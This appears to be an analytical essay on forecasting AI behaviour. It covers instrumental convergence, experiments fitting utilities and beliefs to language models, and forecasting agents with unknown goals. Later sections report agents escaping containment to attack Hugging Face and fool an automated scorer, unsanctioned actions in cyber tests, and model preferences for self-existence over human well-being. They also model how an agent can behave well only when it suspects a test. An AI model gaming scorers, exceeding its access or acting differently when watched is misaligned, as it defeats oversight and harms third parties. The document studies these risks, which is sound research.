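Bostrom's argument about resources assumes that acquiring them promotes almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promotes" means. Putting up an umbrella seems to promote staying dry because it makes staying dry more likely than doing nothing would. But doing nothing can't always be the point of comparison. If a job applicant will be hired unless they contact the department, doing nothing promotes their goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

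Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. This makes some alarming statements harmless. For example, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, given almost any goal he might have, but we need to worry about this only if he is likely to face that choice.

The same applies to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none would promote nearly any goal, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. We could ensure that it has a third by giving every agent easy access to a moderate amount. The dangerous claim is that acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate one promotes nearly any goal, and Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one. Someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with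 extreme wealth.

A defender could reply that extra resources nearly always help a little, since plans can fail in many ways. This reply works only for agents that lose almost nothing by acquiring resources, which is the assumption Gallow warned about. Suppose an umbrella has a 1 per cent chance of breaking in the rain. Agent A loses 10 in utility by getting soaked, so a spare would add about 0.1 to A's expected utility. If carrying the spare lowers A's utility by another 2, A should leave it at home. An agent that didn't mind carrying things at all would take the spare, and perhaps a third umbrella.

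The other obvious reply is that some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, have no natural stopping point. Sharadin answers that Bostrom would need to show that such goals are common. He also applies the distinction between having resources and pursuing them, because trying to get extreme amounts is harder, and can fail more disastrously, than trying to get moderate amounts. These are fair points against a claim about nearly all goals, but they don't rule out that people will deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as maximising a company's profits.

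Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the agent wants. On this account, acquiring money usually promotes only the goal of having money. If an agent wants to count grains of sand, for example, getting money doesn't increase the number it has counted. The account seems a poor way to predict behaviour, because agents often take steps that bring the world closer to their goal only later. Sharadin allows that raising the chance of success may also count as promotion, but then the problem of alternatives returns.

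### Would an agent keep its goals?

Gallow's analysis supports one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. Bostrom reasons that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a utility function that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter.

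Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail in this way.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* considers a version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight and never finish unless she presses a button on the first day. The argument made by Southan and his co-authors implies that she can leave the button alone without ever being irrational, since she paints while she has the goal and stops when she no longer has it. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to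 press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

Southan answers that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still treat failing at that goal as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then. Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent. One scores every future moment by the goals it has now, so it has a reason to protect them. The other scores each moment by the goals it will have then, so it would be willing to switch to goals that are easier to satisfy.

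Suppose it will certainly rain tomorrow, and A can take a pill tonight that permanently removes A's dislike of getting wet. After taking it, A will leave the umbrella at home and get soaked. If A wants to keep a suit dry, getting soaked still counts as a loss of 10, compared with 2 for carrying the umbrella, so A should refuse the pill. If A only wants to avoid the unpleasant feeling, the pill removes both the feeling and the need for an umbrella, so A should take it.

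On the standard account, an agent chooses according to the utility function it has at the time. So the critic is right about Marian if her utility depends on the colour of the wall regardless of what she wants on the second day. Southan and his co-authors are right that this isn't true of every possible goal. Southan also accepts that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as having been built to care about things as people do. But they would then do so because of what those particular systems are like, not because instrumental rationality requires it.

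### What the predictions assume

All the calculations about random goals treat the agent as a draw from a large collection of possible agents. Thorstad doubts that this describes an agent that has learned its values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Reshuffling could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to become a criminal either, even though under most reshufflings he would then value a crime most. A commenter on Gallow's draft similarly thought that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training process produces.

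Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems have random goals. His argument matters most if training is too unreliable for developers to be sure they have removed whatever tendencies an agent would otherwise have. He remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of a superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish the true probability.

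The prediction also depends on the agent's information. The 3/4 figure assumes that the agent knows what is behind each door. An agent that mixes up the two doors will choose the narrow one with probability 3/4. If the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be right or mistaken about the doors, the prediction falls to 1/2, even though the doors haven't changed.

| Prediction | Goals | Options | Information |
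|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the wide door with probability 3/4 | Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite | The agent can choose freely once inside | The agent knows what is behind each door |
| The agent is equally likely to choose either door when chance picks | Utilities are also independent and symmetric around the same average | The agent has no control once inside | The agent knows the chances |
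| The agent always chooses more power | It prefers some outcomes to others | One situation allows improvements on the other in every direction | The agent knows what it could achieve in each |
| The agent keeps its final goals | They concern future events, whatever it wants by then | Changing them brings no larger benefit | The agent foresees how the change would affect its acts |
| The agent seeks extreme rather than moderate resources | Extra resources help, and it doesn't much mind what acquiring them involves | The attempt is cheap or likely to succeed | The agent knows its chances |

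An observer can predict that an agent will always choose the more powerful option while assuming almost nothing about its goals, but only when the agent loses nothing by taking that option. Tarsney thinks real agents rarely if ever face such choices, because nearly everything they do closes off some possibilities. When there is a trade-off, the observer has to know how much the agent cares about what it would give up.

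## Do language models act on stable preferences and beliefs?

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences and beliefs of AI systems and to test whether the measurements predict what the systems do. Most of this work is on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. They can answer questions or make choices in response to a prompt, the text a user gives them.

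Language models are in one way easier to study than people, whose beliefs may change between choices. A researcher can give a model the same information in a fresh conversation as often as necessary and change only the available options. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses this method to estimate how often a model would choose each act on the same evidence. However, the choices are usually hypothetical, so the model doesn't face their consequences.

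### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with only A or B. Because the answers varied, the researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

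They then looked for utilities that would produce these frequencies. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μ*x* and a variance of σ*x*², and similarly for *y*, the probability of choosing *x* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a dry walk has an average utility of 1 and a wet walk 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model then picks the dry walk 84 per cent of the time.

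The better such utilities fit the answers, the closer the preferences are to a single ranking. A model that chose at random, once for each pair, would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, and utilities described those preferences better. The researchers report some alarming preferences, including cases where models valued their own existence above human well-being.

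Averaging over both orders hides one kind of inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", it will choose each outcome half the time, and the method will class it as indifferent. The utilities therefore describe a model's average answer, and an observer may also need to know which option came first to predict a particular answer. The model also gives up nothing by answering, so its answers don't show whether it would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

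### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities by the same method to four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives, such as those of 1,000 people from a named country or 60 giant pandas, and the fourth was political policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

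Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman made three other comparisons using similar prompts.

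| First version | Second version | How often the first won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to try hard | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model a "world-class" writer | Calls it a "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so a preferred outcome had no detectable effect. Urging the models to try hard made a large difference, which shows that they could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. Small differences in utility don't explain the result, since promises further apart in a model's ranking had no more effect than promises close together. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

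On the standard account, however, a preference for the prize isn't enough to make effort rational. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and trying harder raises an agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The extra effort is then worth 2. But if the agent thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance the sponsor exists, the effort is worth 0.02, and even a tiny drawback would outweigh it. The experiment measured the models' preferences but not whether they believed the promise.

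The harmful outcomes give some evidence that the models didn't ignore the prize. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models not to help, and that training might make the writing worse whether or not a model believes in the sponsor. The result is therefore strong evidence against predicting effort from the fitted utilities alone, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences about these outcomes.

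Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires of the kind that motivate animals, and that alarming preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Even if a model's preferences don't change how hard it works, it might still act on them when its task is to choose. For example, a model that ranks the lives of people from one country above those of another might give biased advice to a charity. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier 2026 experiment by Katarina Slama and co-authors, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

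### Choosing investments

A choice between outcomes such as a parrot and a law shows little about how a model weighs one consideration against another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a more precise trade-off by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Seven were versions of Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen, whose internal workings can be inspected. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason first.

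Before a model produces a letter, it calculates a score for every possible continuation. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of choosing "A" over "B". Buchanan and Foster could therefore measure the strength of an open model's preference from a single prompt. For most of the other models, they estimated it by asking the same question repeatedly.

They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has a utility of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and another has an expected return of 14 and a standard deviation of 30. A chooser with β below about 0.0052 should take the riskier one. The estimates imply that Qwen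 would take it about 62 per cent of the time and Ministral about 38 per cent, after correcting for the order of the options.

All twelve models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They also rarely made cyclic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On a scale where 1 is perfect transitivity, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

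The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant features of the menu. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label over the other. This costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are the same, but it can also affect a close choice between different ones. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others changed the odds between the original two, as if offering someone a second, identical umbrella with a hole in it made them less likely to choose the good umbrella over going without. Buchanan and Foster found that such changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred an option, not which one it preferred, so they matter mainly when two options are nearly equal.

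Wording can have larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose whether to buy a premium product, with prompts that suggested buying either for pleasure or for practical use. Every model was more likely to buy it when the prompt suggested pleasure, and the average model was more than twice as likely. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36 per cent.

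The effect of a special treat may be rational. A treat could be a different outcome from an ordinary purchase, just as taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. The words could also tell the model what the buyer wants. The effect of the gift card is harder to justify this way, unless the buyer can use the card only for certain things. In either case, an observer who had fitted the model's utilities with one wording would predict its choices poorly with another.

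A developer can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B with a target β of 0.0045 and estimated its β at 0.00456 on menus it had not seen in training. The retrained model was also almost indifferent between identical portfolios. A trained preference like this is a much stronger basis for prediction than a default one, but they tested it only on portfolios.

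### From questionnaires to games

Unlike investment choices, choices in a game can depend on what other players will do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three games in which each player's private interest conflicts with the group's. One was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a project that benefits everybody. The others were about managing a shared resource and avoiding a collective risk.

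The researchers instructed models to play 24 characters with different priorities, such as concern for the environment. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of preferences. In the games and the tests, they estimated how much weight each character put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

A player who contributes nothing to a public project may be selfish, or may not have thought beyond the present round, so the researchers also estimated how the models made decisions. They allowed for models that give less weight to later rounds, sometimes plan only one step ahead, repeat their last action or choose at random. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't avoid making such assumptions about the planner. With these assumptions, the researchers predicted choices they had held back better than when they assumed that the models planned perfectly.

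Preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But a description of preferences and ways of deciding, fitted to one game, helped predict play in the others. The characters' estimated priorities also broadly matched their instructions, with exceptions that depended on the model and the game. So the games had something in common that the tests did not capture, perhaps because the models had to weigh several aims at once in the games.

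### One belief behind sixteen answers

Beliefs are easier to check because a researcher can ask about the same event in many ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all of a model's answers about an event. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3, and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra).

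The experiment covered three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

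For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen answers. Three were about how likely the event was. One was a decision without further guidance, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve were decisions where the prompt specified when to act, in three equivalent forms. For A's choice about the umbrella, the three would be:

- Carry it if the chance of rain is at least 20 per cent.
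- Treat leaving it at home on a wet day as a mistake four times as costly as carrying it on a dry one.
- Accept a bet that wins 4 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

All three have a threshold of 0.2, so anyone who follows them should act in the same cases.

If the answers could depend on the belief in any way, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and success would not be evidence of anything. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the relationship to be simple. In particular, a stronger belief that the patient is ill could never make the model less likely to recommend screening.

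They inferred the belief from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also explained between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Both figures were much lower for weaker models and generally rose with capability.

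For the most capable models, the method still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation when applied to a new subject and a new form of decision. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

Weaker models often treated the equivalent forms differently, and tended to need a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. This may help explain a finding by Arka Pal and co-authors in 2025, who compared models' bets with their stated beliefs and concluded that their confidence and actions don't align. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet gains 0.8 points on average, so refusing it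 looks inconsistent. But the model may have a stable belief and be cautious about bets. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the difference between the forms largely disappeared.

The belief may also be specific to a conversation rather than general to the model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Predictions were better when they inferred the belief from answers that followed the same reasoning. An observer who measures a model's belief in one conversation can therefore misjudge what it will do in the next, even if the evidence is identical.

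### Information that a stated probability leaves out

Smolin and Wilder's prompts usually specified what counts as a mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests stated beliefs when the model's preferences are unknown. Its main idea is that a stated probability should reflect everything the agent knows about the event.

Suppose A says the chance of rain is 0.3 on each of 100 days and carries an umbrella on 50 of them. It rains on 30 days, so the stated probability looks accurate. But A carried the umbrella on 25 of the rainy days and left it at home on only 5. A must have known more than the stated probability conveyed. This follows whether A likes or hates rain, but it assumes that A's utility depends only on the act and the weather.

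The researchers applied the test to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases were patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, and children who had a fever or wouldn't stop crying. For each case, each model gave a probability for a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, either made a decision or deferred it. In all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, the decisions contained information about the patient that the stated probability did not.

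The stated probabilities were usually missing little information. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the average squared error in predicting the diagnosis by 5 or 6 per cent for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. The models also mostly acted as if they took their stated probabilities into account. As the stated probability of an illness rises, choices should shift towards the acts that suit that illness, and only one of the 16 combinations clearly broke this rule.

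These failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. Even if a model has a stable belief, one stated number may be an imprecise report of it, and the model's decisions will then contain some information that the number doesn't. When Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from all sixteen answers, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the truth. The two experiments also used different models. They are not independent checks, because Bryan Wilder is an author of both.

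The same medical study tested the rule that an agent's expected posterior should equal its prior. Each model gave the probability of a diagnosis before learning some fact about the patient, and the probabilities it would give after each possible answer. The average of the later probabilities often didn't match the first one, and no model was consistently best. So a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities fairly well even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model is sincere, because a sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and make decisions to match.

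### Estimating costs and probabilities together

An observer needs a model's probabilities to work out how it weighs different mistakes, because the same diagnosis can imply quite different preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied the same four models and medical problems. Suppose a model has to classify a patient as either ill or healthy, and it classifies the patient as ill. If it assigns illness a probability of 0.3, the diagnosis implies that it treats a missed illness as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a probability of 0.8, the diagnosis implies only that it treats a missed illness as at least a quarter as bad.

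Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Using a statistical method that allowed for some randomness, they then looked for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision that best explained the choices. They also asked each model directly how it weighed these penalties. The table gives the share of decisions that were optimal under each set of penalties.

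| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models' stated preferences predicted their decisions poorly. The models usually exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The fitted costs predicted decisions better, but some of this success came from settings where models deferred nearly every decision. A very low cost of deferring explains that behaviour but reveals little about how the model would choose between the two diagnoses.

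The estimates barely changed when the researchers added random noise to the stated probabilities, so they don't depend on those probabilities being exact. But because of the problem of state-dependent utility, a model could still be acting on beliefs that consistently differ from those it states.

The researchers also tried to change each input separately. When a prompt told a model which costs to use, the model's decisions usually moved in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. They also predicted how much each prompt would improve the decisions if it replaced the model's costs and left its probabilities unchanged. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements.

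Supplying the true probability of illness had a less predictable effect. If it had changed only the models' beliefs, the fitted costs should have predicted how much the decisions would improve, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. Models given the probability deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Refitting the costs to these new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but this used the same behaviour the researchers wanted to predict.

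A forecast changes only A's beliefs, but in these models one piece of information changed both the apparent beliefs and preferences. Even an observer who had measured the two separately would have predicted the effect of new information badly.

### Which predictions carry over

The experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they involve different kinds of prediction. The source of the goal also matters.

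| What researchers measured | What they tried to predict | Where the goal came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between outcomes | More choices of the same kind | The model's defaults | 94.4% correct |
| Choices between outcomes | Better writing for a preferred prize | The model's defaults | No detectable effect |
| Standard tests of preferences | Play in three games | An assigned character | No consistent success |
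| Play in one game | Play in the other games | An assigned character | Some success |
| Answers about likelihood | Decisions about the same event | Mostly the prompt | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 for capable models |

Preferences predicted behaviour best when the new choice closely resembled earlier ones. The games resembled each other more than they resembled the standard tests, and they also predicted each other better. A model's ranking of outcomes can be perfectly consistent and still not affect how well it writes an essay. Testing the situation one wants to predict is therefore better than repeating the same kind of question many times.

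Beliefs carried over more successfully, but Smolin and Wilder had the advantage that their prompts supplied most of the preferences the model was supposed to act on. Twelve of their thirteen decisions came with a threshold, a bet or a set of costs. In the medical studies, the model had to decide how bad each mistake was, and the fitted costs explained between 61 and 82 per cent of decisions. The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the standard account, on which a belief alone doesn't determine an act.

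More capable models were more consistent in several of these experiments. Their rankings contained fewer cycles, their answers about an event were closer to fitting a single belief, and their answers varied less between equivalent wordings. But although all seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had consistent rankings, none reliably wrote better when offered a prize it preferred. A more consistent ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will start pursuing the outcomes it ranks highest.

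None of the models named here is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest models of their own time because of the cost. Most of the experiments ended after one answer, whereas a system that works on a task for hours makes thousands of choices and acts partly on its own earlier reasoning. Five short pieces of reasoning about one patient produced noticeably different beliefs, so a measurement made at the start of a long task may be out of date well before the end.

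## What can be forecast about an AI system whose values are unknown?

Forecasters often have no recent measurement, or none at all, of what an AI system wants or believes. They can still forecast its behaviour if they have another premise to work from, which may concern the system's limits, the means that are useful for most goals, or the system's past behaviour.

### What each forecast assumes

Forecasts based on physical, budget or access limits assume the least about an agent's goals. An agent with 50 hours of computing time can't use 60, whatever it wants, just as Becker's random shoppers can't spend more than they have. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when some of them took action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and restricted its agents' internet access, as it explains in *Building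 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, a reason that doesn't depend on the models' goals.

A forecast based on an AI system's limits fails if the forecaster is wrong about those limits. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). An isolated agent still can't reach the internet, but a forecaster may wrongly believe that an agent is isolated.

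Other forecasts assume only that the agent's goal belongs to some wide class. Tarsney's point about free information implies that, under almost any goal, a coding agent with a program to repair has no reason to refuse a free manual. The forecast no longer holds if the manual takes half the agent's budget.

Measured goals and beliefs allow more specific forecasts. If a medical model estimates the chance of an illness at 0.3, and its threshold for diagnosis is 0.2, it should diagnose the illness. The forecast will be wrong if the model reasons about the case again and lowers its estimate to 0.15.

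A forecaster can also extend a past trend without mentioning goals. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

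The same method works for conduct. In AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate is about 11 to 35 per cent. This forecast applies only to more runs under the same conditions, which AISI has since changed. To forecast what the model would do with restricted internet access, we need some idea of why it acted as it did.

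A model that never misbehaves in testing may still misbehave in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials of this kind without sabotaging anything. Its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, since a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. In 10,000 uses, that rate would mean about 100 cases of sabotage, and possibly more if the model behaves differently outside the trials.

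### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve without predicting its actions. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) considers a game between the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to predict either player's moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. But he expects Kasparov to win. A draw or a loss would count against his belief that Kasparov is the better player, so the belief is testable even though he can't predict the moves.

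Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. With three possible directions at each of ten junctions, there are 59,049 sequences of turns, and most don't lead to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He assumes that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

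To predict what a capable agent will bring about, we need to know what it wants. In chess, the rules define winning, and we can usually assume that a champion wants to win. But if Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose, his skill would have made it easier for him to lose convincingly. We have no similar basis for assuming what an unfamiliar AI system wants, so if we know only that it is very capable, we can predict that it will probably achieve something, but not what.

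A commenter on the essay objects that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without predicting its bounces, even though it isn't intelligent. Another replies that if we knew the probability of every bounce, we could work out where the ball would end up without mentioning a goal. But the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to each of Kasparov's moves reflect his own ignorance of chess, and he couldn't work out from them who will win. Also, if somebody covers the hole, the ball comes to rest elsewhere, but a driver who meets a closed road looks for another way to the airport.

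Knowing a system's target can be enough to predict the outcome, even if the system is very simple. Another commenter points out that if a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

People often worry about how an AI system will pursue its goal. Suppose a company tells a capable agent to make a program pass its tests. We can predict that the program will pass, but the agent might either repair the program or alter the tests. The prediction fails if the goal is impossible for the agent, and its attempts may then be much harder to foresee.

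### Several motives for one act

The attack on Hugging Face began with OpenAI giving agents cybersecurity tasks, roughly a third of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

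Before the investigation, Ajeya Cotra thought the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their tasks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she explains that they had already found a general way to work out the answers. Most attacked to get information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The last column of the table is our inference about when each reason would stop applying.

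| Reason for joining | Agents | When it would no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 | The agent already knows how scoring works |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 | The agent can solve the task itself |
| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | The agent expects no further use for them |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 | The agent works alone |
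| To help other agents | 21 | No other agent would benefit |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. But if the counts are right, at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons, so even someone who reads an agent's reasoning may be unable to tell which reason was decisive. The AI classifier labelled information about the scorer or access to its code as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

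These motives lead to different forecasts. If an agent wants only answers, it has no reason to keep attacking a site once the answers are moved elsewhere. If it wants to know how the scorer works, moving the answers makes no difference. An agent that joins only because others give it work might be harmless on its own. One that wants to help the group may act against its own score, and some agents did run experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

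Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an inquiry into such an incident should answer this question and others, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

The agents' beliefs mattered as much as their motives. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had worked out. A forecaster who knew the agents wanted to pass but assumed they knew how the scoring worked would have predicted some quick cheating and probably no attack.

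### Does the system think it is in a test?

Developers test a system to forecast how it will behave in real use, but the system may have reason to behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a shortcut raises an agent's utility by 1 in real use. In a test, the developer notices the shortcut and retrains the agent, which lowers its utility by 4. If *q* is the agent's probability that it is in a test, the shortcut has an expected value of (1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 1 − 5*q*. The agent should take the shortcut only if *q* is below 0.2.

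Good behaviour is worthwhile for this agent only when a test is likely enough, just as carrying an umbrella is worthwhile for A only when the chance of rain is above 0.2. If the agent puts the chance of a test at 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.05 in use, it will behave well in every test and take every shortcut in use, although its utility function never changes. An agent that dislikes shortcuts would have the same test record, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents.

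The test can predict the agent's behaviour even if the agent's beliefs differ between the two settings. If it puts the chance of a test at 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.5 in use, it will behave well in both, because both figures are above its threshold for behaving well. A developer could exploit this by secretly turning 30 per cent of apparently real tasks into tests. If the agent knows this share but can't tell which tasks are tests, it has reason to behave well on all of them. But the developer has to guess the threshold, which depends on how much the agent wants what the shortcut offers.

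This is a practical problem for current systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

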